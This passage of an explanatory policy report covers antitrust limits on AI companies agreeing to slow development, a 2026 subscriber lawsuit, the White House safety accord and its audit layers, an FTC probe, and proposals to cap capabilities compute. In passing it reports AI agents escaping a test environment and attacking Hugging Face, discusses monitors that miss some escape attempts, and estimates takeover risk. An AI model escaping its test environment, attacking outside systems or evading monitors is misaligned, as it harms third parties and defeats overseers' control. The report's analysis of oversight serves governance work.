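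The engineers' argument closely resembles Amodei's claim that competition makes developers careless, but two differences could help AI companies. The engineers and lawyers stood to earn more from their agreements, while developers who slowed down might earn less. Courts also usually reserve the per se rule for conduct they know well, and an agreement to slow a technology that could cause a catastrophe would be new to them. Even under the rule of reason, the companies would have to present safety as a benefit to customers or competition, and a lower risk of disaster for people who never buy an AI product fits poorly into that test.

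The table sets out how these principles would probably apply. The last two rows are the least certain.

| What rivals do | Likely treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Jointly ask the government to limit the pace | Lawful | Courts protect joint petitions to government |
| Share information about attacks, flaws and incidents | Rule of reason, low risk | It limits nobody's output, provided they leave out prices and release plans |
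| Write common safety tests that each may choose to use | Rule of reason, fairly low risk | Standards can improve products |
| Agree not to release models that fail a common test | Probably rule of reason | It limits output, but as part of a safety standard |
| Agree on a delay, a compute cap or a speed limit | Possibly illegal per se | Its direct aim is to limit output |

Companies can also use safety standards to shut out rivals. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), a steel company and its allies packed a fire-safety association's annual meeting to vote down plastic pipes for electrical wiring. The Supreme Court let the verdict against the steel company stand. A shared AI test would therefore carry less antitrust risk if smaller developers and independent experts had a say in it.

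A company that breaks section 1 can face criminal charges, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. If an illegal slowdown made a subscription worth one dollar a month less to 10 million customers, they would lose 120 million dollars over a year, and the companies would owe 360 million. In the two-company game, each developer gains 3 billion dollars from joint caution, so it would still sign if those damages were the only legal consequence. But courts also won't enforce an illegal agreement, so neither company could sue the other for breaking its promise to slow down.

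### Legal ways to cooperate

The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate about waivers suggests, because several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

The lightest option is a business review letter. Companies describe a plan to the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, which says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. A favourable letter would give developers some reassurance about sharing information on incidents or writing common tests. But it would not stop private plaintiffs or state attorneys general from suing, and the department can change its mind.

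The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives more protection to joint research. It guarantees that courts will apply the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government of their project owe only actual damages if they lose an antitrust suit. In the subscription example, that would cut the damages from 360 million dollars to 120 million. The act would suit a joint laboratory for alignment research but not an agreement to slow development, because it generally excludes agreements that restrict members' other research. Organisations that write standards get similar protection, but the companies that take part in them do not.

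If a government waiver were only a promise not to prosecute, customers could still sue. Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the president can approve voluntary agreements between companies to serve national defence, and companies that follow them gain a defence against antitrust claims, including private ones. That might cover some joint work on AI safety, but it would need the administration's support, and the president opposes slowing down.

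Congress could also pass an antitrust exemption. According to Kitson, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a limited one, reportedly included in a defence bill, for sharing data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. It would let developers warn one another of dangers but not agree on a delay. An American exemption would not protect them in other countries either. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW 875 million euros for agreeing with Daimler to limit competition in technology for cleaning diesel exhaust. European regulators could raise the same objection to an agreement to hold back AI research.

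A statute that limited the pace directly would avoid most of these problems. Companies that obey a law are not agreeing with one another, and the law also binds developers who would never have joined an agreement. In September Amodei asked for help with coordination between companies. His second essay emphasizes legislation more, and would limit the pace through the 60-to-90-day wait. He also wants mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, and a ban on training or deploying models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match. He opposes letting companies use compliance as a defense against lawsuits, and he wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas.

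### Who wants a waiver

Amodei argues that some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally risky without government support. The government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" but would not have to join them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Without a waiver, a cautious company lawyer might stop even conversations that are probably lawful, because the company would have to go to court to confirm that they are.

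OpenAI says companies can start without an antitrust exemption. Altman welcomed federal safety rules but did not think developers needed to wait for them or for an exemption "to begin the work of providing this confidence". Lehane also put collective safety ahead of obtaining an exemption.

These two positions conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI is probably right about outside evaluators, shared tests and warnings about attacks, which either require no agreement or carry little legal risk. Amodei is right that a joint limit on pace carries much more legal risk. Altman's version of pacing does not need such a limit, because each company slows down only as far as its own safety work requires. But under his version, a company that did less safety work would move faster, and no agreement would give others grounds to object.

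Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, opposes a waiver for a different reason. He fears that "a handful of the most powerful labs based in one country" would decide both the standards and the speed of the technology. He argues that if AI is as important as these labs claim, they should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Cohere competes with them and could be hurt by standards they designed, but antitrust law exists partly to protect smaller rivals, so this is also a reason to take his objection seriously. The objection is strongest against a limit that the labs agree on in private. A narrow exemption for warnings about attacks would give the leading labs much less power, especially if smaller developers received the warnings too.

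The Trump administration has made a similar complaint in harsher terms, calling AI companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The breadth of that request weakens the argument for a waiver limited to certain safety conversations, because opponents can more easily portray any exemption as cover for a cartel.

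Statutory limits also have critics. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei's second essay discusses how to align AI but not how to align the officials who would control it. He also thinks rules written for companies with large legal teams would let those companies shut out newcomers. A statute at least gives smaller developers a chance to argue their case in public, which a private agreement need not provide.

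### The lawsuit against four developers

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, they live in Florida and California and want to represent paying customers across the country. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, and that this would make ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini subscriptions less valuable.

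The plaintiffs rely heavily on public statements. They say that the coordination began to take shape with the employees' letter in July and that most of it took place on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's proposals. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety.

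To win, the plaintiffs must show that the companies made an agreement rather than merely expressing the same opinion. The letter is weak evidence of an agreement, because its signatories asked the government to act. The replies to Amodei are somewhat stronger evidence, since competitors can reassure one another without meeting by publicly announcing that they will all slow down. But the main thing OpenAI clearly accepted that day was embedded evaluators, which don't limit output. The talks among OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could matter more if the court lets the plaintiffs see records of them and those records mention release dates or training plans. Lehane did not name SpaceXAI as one of the three companies, so such records might not help the case against it.

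The plaintiffs also need to show that customers lost something. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay and two more models in November, according to Tech Trenches, and Google released its four Gemini models that autumn. Anthropic's delay in pre-training is better evidence of slower development. But the delay became public after the plaintiffs sued, and Anthropic presents it as its own decision.

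SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoked arbitration, a private process outside the courts. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October. On 16 November, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that the judge had refused to separate the company from the case. The ruling concerned who must defend the case together, and did not settle whether the four companies had agreed to anything or whether the subscribers may sue on behalf of all the others.

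## The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and President Trump signed a one-page safety document at the White House, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). The accord calls on each company to adopt four layers of controls and audits, but it doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. Eleven days earlier, subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow down.

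### How the companies reached the terms

In August the administration was weighing two ways to oversee frontier developers, according to Al Bayan's Arabic summary of a Politico report. One was an independent body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. It would have tested advanced models before release, and Hassabis and some senior officials supported it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told Trump in a phone call that he opposed it. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, had proposed a looser, voluntary body like the film studios' trade association, and Musk backed that approach. The accord is closer to Sacks's idea, though it doesn't create a body.

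Zuckerberg drafted the text himself. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the week before the signing. Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, and they discussed concerns about AI regulation. Zuckerberg then talked to Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, about principles that the main AI companies could accept before they next met Trump. NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026) adds that Zuckerberg sent a draft to other executives and that Huang helped win them over. In *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Politico's sources also described Zuckerberg as the chief architect, and two of them said that Huang and administration officials helped shape the text.

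The process took about a week, whereas the EU's code of practice took more than nine months and involved nearly 1,000 participants. The people named in these accounts are executives, officials and the Speaker. None is an outside evaluator or a consumer representative.

Several executives came to the White House lunch but did not sign. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir. Microsoft and Amazon had signed the 2023 commitments, and as cloud providers they hold records that an auditor might need. No developer from outside the United States signed. Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI while Altman was speaking at the company's developer conference.

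### What the text commits them to

The accord begins by making every company responsible for "developing its own technology safely", so no signatory takes on any responsibility for what its rivals do. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text, including the four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They also ensure that models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
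2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this, receives reports from the teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The first layer covers training as well as deployment. A promise limited to released products would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they escaped during a test.

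The accord's wording is weaker than this list suggests, because the signatories say only that they "believe each company should" implement the four layers. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a government lawyer would strike both "believe" and "should" from a binding agreement, because nobody can prove such a statement false. "Will" appears only where the companies promise to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". This is the accord's firmest promise, and the meetings carry some antitrust risk.

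The closing sentence is a little stronger. It says that turning the measures into law "may make sense" over time and that, whatever the law requires, "each of our companies are committed to doing this". This commits the companies to adopting the four layers, but it sets no date and leaves each company to decide what its layers contain.

### The test for foreign investors

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments in American companies for risks to national security and can negotiate agreements with the companies to reduce those risks. By law, these agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In Homeland Security Newswire, a writer who worked on such agreements suggests judging the accord by the same standard.

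A term is effective if complying with it reduces the danger. It is verifiable if someone outside the company can establish whether the company has complied, and monitorable if they can keep checking. It is enforceable if a breach has consequences. The table applies these criteria to each clause.

| Clause | Effective? | Verifiable? | Monitorable? | Enforceable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Only if they are strict, and the text sets no minimum | Hardly, since "robust" has no measure | By the company's own team and auditor | No |
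| Internal team | Only if it can overrule product managers | Its existence is, its influence is not | By the board committee | No |
| External auditor | Only with enough access and skill | The appointment is, if the company names the auditor | Not by outsiders, since no report has to be public | No |
| Board committee | Potentially, since directors can give executives orders | Its membership is | Not by outsiders | No |
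| Regular meetings | Depends on the standards they produce | Yes, if the companies announce them | Poorly, since the text sets no frequency | No |

The external audit, which looks like the strongest safeguard, checks only whether controls operate as intended. Suppose a company builds a monitor to catch 60 percent of agents' attempts to leave a test environment. An auditor could confirm that the monitor does so, even though 40 of every 100 attempts would go unnoticed. The accord has no equivalent of the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifier, which would judge whether the safeguards are adequate.

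Directors can overrule a chief executive in principle, but Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta and can replace the directors on the board committee that would oversee him. The text doesn't define what makes a committee independent.

No clause is enforceable. The accord sets no penalty for breaches, so it cannot meet the compliance condition even if the auditor catches every one. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and a company that depends on federal contracts or goodwill might hesitate to embarrass him. But a president can apply that kind of pressure for reasons unrelated to safety, or not apply it at all.

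### What was new for the signatories

All six companies already had safety frameworks, which California has required large developers to follow since January 2026. For most signatories, the first two layers therefore describe work they were already doing or had to do by law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) also notes that many developers already had internal safety teams.

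Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to have embedded evaluators, which is a bigger commitment than the third layer. An auditor under the accord only has to assess the controls, and could do so in one short visit. The layer adds more for Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, which had made no such promise. Google and xAI had agreed to let a government centre test their models, but testing a model doesn't show whether the company's monitoring would notice an agent escaping. Business Standard's *US AI accord* says the third layer is valuable because someone other than the developer assesses whether its safeguards work. Illinois will require annual audits of frontier developers from 2028, so the accord could bring some of these audits forward by a year or more.

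The fourth layer could change most at Google, where the AI Safety Index's reviewers could not tell who had the power to halt a release. Naming a board committee would at least make clear who was responsible, though the accord doesn't give the committee explicit power to halt anything.

The government has no role in any of the accord's four layers. By 1 August officials had finished a framework for the voluntary reviews that Trump ordered in June. On the day they were due to brief companies on it, the White House would not comment on whether it would publish the framework, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. The accord doesn't mention these reviews, so a company could satisfy all four layers without showing a model to an official.

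### The task force and the December deadlines

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy on AI. According to Crowell & Moring, its four leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. The force is to consult companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, then report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027.

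Members of the force met the six companies on 3 December to discuss how to carry out the accord. The White House then announced the first deadlines, 65 days after the signing. CNA (2026) quotes most of the terms.

| Deadline | What the companies are to do | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | "agreed to" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how and when they will introduce technical controls | "agreed to" |
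| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for their controls | "committed to" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | "will aim to" |

These dates make the accord easier to check, since anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. They are less demanding for the technical controls. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes the White House as saying that the companies will announce "a roadmap and timeline" for these controls. A company could meet the December deadline by publishing a plan to finish its controls in 2028. The January deadline requires standards for the controls, but a company can write a standard before its controls meet it.

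Companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so each company and its auditor may have to agree on a contract before they know what the auditor will measure. The phrase "minimum internal standards" suggests that each company will write its own. If the six write different standards, clean audits will be of little use for comparing the companies.

The accord and the reported terms of the December meeting also leave open who can be an auditor. They set no rule on other business between an auditor and the company it audits, so Anthropic could presumably name Faculty despite its ties to Faculty's owner, Accenture. OpenAI might name one of its embedded assessors, but would have to widen the assessor's task. Business Standard notes that the accord has no common or government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies could have agreed to use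 only auditors who had passed the validation process that California's new laws create.

The terms do not require a company to publish an audit, or even a summary of one. The auditor reports to the board committee, and the public may learn only that an audit took place. The White House has not announced what happens if a company misses a date.

### How a voluntary promise can acquire legal force

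The FTC might be able to supply the missing penalty. Federal law bans unfair or deceptive commercial practices, and the FTC can sue companies that use them. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. A promise can be deceptive even if no law required the company to make it. For example, a shop doesn't have to offer refunds, but the FTC can sue it for advertising refunds it never intends to pay.

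The accord's wording gives the FTC little basis for a deception claim. The statement that each company "should" have an auditor is an opinion. Saying that the companies "are committed" describes an intention, and is false only if a company never meant to act on it. The December promises are more specific, but a company that tried to hire an auditor and failed has not necessarily deceived anyone.

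The legal risk grows once a company claims to have complied. If a developer tells business customers that an independent auditor has confirmed that its controls work, when the auditor examined only two of the ten, the FTC could call that claim deceptive. It would then have to show that the claim mattered to customers. The companies' own publicity might help the FTC show this, since Zuckerberg wrote that the accord should give people "more confidence" in the technology, as The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reports.

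A first deception case often ends in an order that tells the company how to behave, and large fines follow only if the company breaks it. In 2012 the FTC finalised an order against Facebook, now Meta, over privacy promises the company had allegedly broken. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. In the two-company game, a penalty of this size would deter cheating if the chance of detection was at least 40 percent. But seven years passed between the order and the fine, and AI developers now release several generations of models in that time.

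Deception law also gives companies a reason to be vague, because each detailed claim a developer publishes about its controls, even good ones, is another statement the FTC can test. A developer that accurately describes poor controls has not deceived anyone. The ban on unfair practices partly makes up for this, because it can apply even when a company has promised nothing. The FTC has used its powers against companies that failed to take reasonable steps to secure customers' data, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*.

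### The FTC's investigation

The day after the signing, a senior FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, for possible unfair or deceptive acts, as ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported. The inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, according to a source in The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, so it isn't a response to the accord.

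In mid-October the FTC sent both companies civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. The subpoenas cover safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The marketing materials matter because a deception case compares what a company told customers with what it did. Officials reportedly also plan to question senior executives under oath and demand information from other organisations. Keith (2026) noted in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that when the investigation became public, the FTC had not said whether it had found violations or what action might follow.

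The investigation may be poorly suited to the worst incidents. OpenAI's agents targeted Hugging Face, whose losses didn't depend on anything OpenAI had told its own customers. Ferguson has suggested a broader theory of responsibility, in which developers who instruct agents in a hacking test should be liable for the harm that results. He objects to treating the agents as people.

Ferguson also attended the White House lunch and helps to lead the Super Intelligence Force. He is investigating two of the signatories while helping to oversee an accord that the president presents as a success. He could use the FTC's findings to press for stronger standards, or he could hesitate to show that signatories had misled the public. Under Ferguson, the FTC has largely aligned itself with Trump's priorities, according to The Indian Express. State attorneys general can bring cases under consumer protection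 law without waiting for the FTC, and eight of them sued OpenAI in October.

### Whether the accord was worth signing

The best argument for the accord is that it brought in companies that had avoided stricter commitments. Meta had refused to sign the EU's code, and xAI had signed only one chapter of it. People on both sides of the industry's dispute about slowing down also signed the accord, including Zuckerberg and Amodei, who each called it "a start". A treaty or statute could not have achieved this in a week.

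The accord could also make later legislation easier. Crowell & Moring point out that the FRONTIER Act includes many of the same principles, such as internal risk management and independent evaluation. Companies that have publicly called outside audits critical will find it harder to tell Congress that audits are impractical. If they hire auditors by 31 December, lawmakers will have some experience to draw on when deciding what an audit should cover.

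Critics reply that a first step can take the place of further action. Sacks treated the accord as a finished achievement and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The Senate's talks on a binding duty of care had stalled by the day of the signing. Nothing indicates that the accord caused this, but opponents of a law could now cite the accord. Homeland Security Newswire makes the more basic objection that nothing in the document changes the companies' commercial incentives to keep pushing the frontier, so a company that expected to gain from carelessness before the accord still expected to gain from it afterward.

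A promise made at a president's request may also not outlast that president. After Trump won the 2024 election, reporters asked the 16 companies that had signed the Biden administration's commitments whether they would keep them. Only some said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*.

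## Proposals to cap the compute spent on making models more capable

The White House accord does not limit how fast its signatories develop AI. In the second half of 2026, several researchers proposed limits that an outsider could check. Most of these would restrict how a company divides its compute. Two detailed plans came from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario supplied some of the starting figures for Gan's models. Both would have developers use most of their compute for customers and safety, and much less for capabilities research.

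### Four options for slowing development

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* appeared in August 2026, a week after employees of AI companies published an open letter on pacing. It offers the United States government four options, and the numbers in them are examples rather than firm recommendations.

| Option | Rule for each company | What an auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Use all compute to run existing models for customers | That no training takes place |
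| Compute floors | Use at least 70% of compute for customers and, eventually, 25% for published safety research | What each job on the company's chips is for |
| Age limit | Use AI in AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months ago | Which models work on research |
| Risk ceiling | Keep the risk of an existential catastrophe below about 1% a month | The company's operations as a whole |

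The project suggests starting with the simplest option and moving towards the harder ones, but using either the floors or the age limit, not both. It treats the pause as a stopgap. A company could prepare for a pause by generating training data in advance, and its engineers could still find cheaper ways to run models during the pause, so some of the progress would arrive in a burst when it ended.

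The two floors add up to 95 percent, which leaves 5 percent for capabilities research and everything else. In an example the project published in November, a company has 7 percent of its chips idle. That company could not meet both floors if they applied to all its compute, so the percentages would have to refer to compute in use.

### Publishing safety research instead of defining it

A floor for safety research normally requires somebody to decide what counts as safety research. The AI Futures Project thinks a regulator would do this badly, because companies know more about their own projects and most of those projects mix safety with capabilities. Its plan would instead let a company count any project towards the floor as long as it published the results and, with some exceptions, the code.

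Requiring companies to publish their safety research reduces what they gain by counting capabilities work as safety research. Suppose a capabilities experiment uses $10 million of compute and produces an advantage worth $30 million if it stays secret, but only $5 million if every rival learns of it at once. The company gains $20 million if it runs the experiment in secret, but loses $5 million if it counts the experiment as safety research and has to publish it. The auditor only has to check that the company published the work.

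The main drawback is that published research may be less useful. A company won't want to reveal its newest algorithms and production code, so its safety researchers may have to study older or simpler systems, and their findings may not hold for the models the company is building. Publishing a capabilities discovery also spreads it to everyone, which removes one company's advantage but may speed up the industry.

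The project would start with a floor of about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if companies used all of that compute on capabilities. Companies could withhold code that reveals a model's architecture, and researchers could ask the auditors for further exceptions. The auditors would see the complete records and ensure that any capabilities findings were made public. If the arrangement produced useful safety work, the floor would rise to about 25 percent. A company could also meet the floor by donating compute to safety nonprofits, whose researchers have no product to protect.

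The project considers one alternative competitive with publication. A company would keep its research secret, and auditors would confirm that the research was for safety and estimate how much the company would gain from any capabilities insights in it. This would protect trade secrets and keep the work relevant to real models, but it would again rely on the judgement that publication was meant to make unnecessary.

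### Old models and risk ceilings

The nine-month age limit is a much longer version of the 14-day wait that Anthropic adopted in November. It would keep a developer's AI-assisted research about three generations behind if the developer made a new model every 90 days, and about nine generations behind if it made one every 30 days. The rule would therefore slow developers only slightly if AI turns out not to speed up research much, so people who doubt that it will might accept the rule.

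Under this rule, the public could use a model before the developer's own researchers did, giving society more time to react. The rule would also delay the development of models capable enough to sabotage safety research or to shape their successors to serve their own aims. But auditors would have to look at what each model did and decide whether it was helping with AI research. If safety work were exempt, companies could evade the rule by labeling other research as safety work.

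A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's post raised two further problems. Capabilities could build up for nine months without real-world evidence of how well the new models behave. It is also hard to say when training ends, because developers often keep adjusting a model after its main training. If every adjustment restarted the nine months, companies would avoid useful repairs, but if none did, a company could keep improving an old model indefinitely.

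The risk ceiling is the project's preferred option in principle. Several outside assessors with employee-like access would each estimate the chance that a company's operations over a coming period lead to catastrophe, and the government would take a weighted average. A company near the ceiling could slow down, but it could also add monitoring, withdraw a misbehaving model or switch to a less efficient design that is easier to understand. The other options don't reward such measures.

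The figure of 1 percent a month comes from an illustration in which a race at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and regulation cuts it to about 40 percent. Three companies that each ran a risk of 1 percent a month would together reach a 40 percent risk after about 17 months. If development took 30 months, each would have to stay below about 0.6 percent a month to keep the total within 40 percent. The project admits that 1 percent is enormous and compares it with the American aviation standard, which allows a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight-hours. The hourly risk at 1 percent a month is about 14,000 times as high, and the outcome would be far worse.

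These estimates would depend heavily on who made them. If three assessors put the monthly risk at 0.4, 0.8 and 2.1 percent, the average is 1.1 percent and the company is in breach. Without the most pessimistic assessor, the average is 0.6 percent and the company complies. Companies would lobby over the choice of assessors, and a government could choose assessors to punish a company it disliked. The project thinks compute floors are harder to abuse in this way, since the same rule applies to everyone and a breach is easier to establish.

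### How a verified disclosure would work

In November the project published *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), which proposed that developers regularly report how they divide their compute and that independent auditors check the reports. These Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures (VCAD) do not limit anything by themselves. A week later, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) set out how a company could produce a VCAD and combined it with a cap on capabilities research. The process has six steps.

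1. **Log every workload.** For a research job, the company records who ran it, on which chips and when, the code and data, and any other jobs or AI agents it started. For a customer's request, it records the account, the model, the amount of text and whether the exchange later feeds into training.
2. **Convert chips to one unit.** Newer chips do more work per hour, so the company converts everything into hours on a standard chip, such as Nvidia's H100.
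3. **Classify the work.** AI classifiers and people sort jobs into capabilities and non-capabilities work. A project that helps both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities.
4. **Estimate idle compute.** This includes spare chips, chips that are down for repairs and new ones that the company has not started using.
5. **Disclose.** The company publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, its conversion ratios and an estimate of the error. It also describes about 30 non-capabilities projects, which it picks at random in proportion to the compute they used.
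6. **Audit.** A third party verifies the disclosure.

The conversion in the second step can change the result. Suppose a company serves customers with 100 old chips and does research with 100 new ones. If a new chip counts as two old ones, research takes 67 percent of the compute, but if it counts as three, research takes 75 percent. A company could lower its reported share by choosing a convenient ratio, so the ratios need to be public and the same for everyone.

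Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the disclosures in documents where false statements carry penalties. They suggest starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then moving to financial reports, where liability is heavier. A chief executive who could be personally embarrassed or sued over a number would have a reason to check it internally before publishing it.

Lifland argues that almost every plan for slowing AI needs VCAD, including plans that never mention compute. For example, to verify Anthropic's 14-day wait, an auditor would have to know that none of the company's chips were running the new model for capabilities research. A rule that a company must monitor all its agents has the same problem, because the company could switch off the monitoring on chips the auditor didn't know about.

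He also argues against limiting only large training runs. Researchers could keep finding better methods in small experiments, and these would accumulate until the next permitted run, when capabilities would jump. Someone could also steal the methods. A limit on all capabilities research would slow the small experiments too.

### The example company before and after

Dean and Larsen illustrate the cap with an invented company. The table gives the share of its compute that goes to each use.

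| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the exchanges feed into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that look for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capabilities research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |
| Total | 100% | 100% |

The plan defines the "trained on" compute in the second row as part of serving customers, and a caption in the blog version, by Larsen and Dean (2026), describes the 2 percent as part of the 19. But the figures then add up to only 98. They add up to 100 if the 2 percent is separate from the 19, which also explains why the plan gives capabilities a total of 66 percent before the change (64 plus 2) and 20 percent after it (19 plus 1). Customers therefore receive 21 percent of the compute at first and 52 percent later.

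Unless this compute counts as capabilities work, a company could collect useful training material from its customers and report all the compute as customer service.

In the example, the cap moves 46 points of compute away from capabilities, with 32 going to customers, 7 to misuse classifiers and 7 to non-capabilities research. Companies should find the cap easier to accept because most of that compute goes to work that earns money. Anthropic's published estimate, about 6 percent of research compute for safety, is similar to the example's starting point, where non-capabilities research takes 4 of 68 research points. However, the categories differ because non-capabilities research can include work unrelated to safety.

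### How much time a cap would buy

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period of very fast progress driven by AI improving AI, by about a year. This cap is tighter than the 20 percent cap in their example. They say they are not very confident in any detail of the plan, and they think a year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use that year to set up something more durable, such as an international agreement.

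Gan's model provides a rough check on the estimate. Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of the compute spent on it, and that total compute doubles every six months. At full speed, with 50 percent of compute going to capabilities, development takes 18 months from an "Automated Coder" (AI so good at programming that a company would rather lose all its human engineers than stop using it) to AI that surpasses top experts. If capabilities research receives a constant *x* percent instead, the period becomes:

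months = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 / √(*x*/50))

Halving the share to 25 percent gives about 22 months, a delay of four months. A 15 percent cap gives a little over 25 months, a delay of about seven months. If the company instead uses 66 percent at full speed, as in Dean and Larsen's example, the delay is about nine months. The delays are fairly short because a slower company has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

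Larsen and Dean estimate a longer delay, of a year, but their cap might also start earlier. Members of the AI Futures Project expect the Automated Coder to arrive between 2027 and 2030, so a cap from January 2027 could also slow progress toward it. Gan's calculation supports a delay of months to a year rather than several years, but it isn't independent evidence because Gan took the 18-month figure from the project.

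The project's August forecasts show how much depends on what companies do with the rest of their compute. For a company with the full floors and 5 percent of its compute left for capabilities, the project assumed that published safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5 percent would, which is equivalent to about a fifth of the safety compute.

The project also found that a constant cap adds most of its extra months while AI is still relatively weak. It would rather have them near the end, when the danger is greater and more capable models could help with safety research. The age limit, by contrast, slows progress less at first and more later.

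### Whether the compute should come from customers

Dean and Larsen propose taking compute from capabilities research and giving most of it to customers. In the baseline of Gan's model, the regulator instead moves compute from customers to safety research and leaves the capabilities share unchanged.

Gan's regulator minimises the cumulative hazard *H*, which is the monthly risk of losing control of AI added up over the whole period. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). Some of the risk grows with the time the company spends using a dangerous model, and some comes with each gain in capability, however slowly the gain arrives. Safety research reduces both kinds of risk.

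The regulator works within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth, and no capability may arrive more than 12 months late. The second limit represents the risk that a rival takes the lead.

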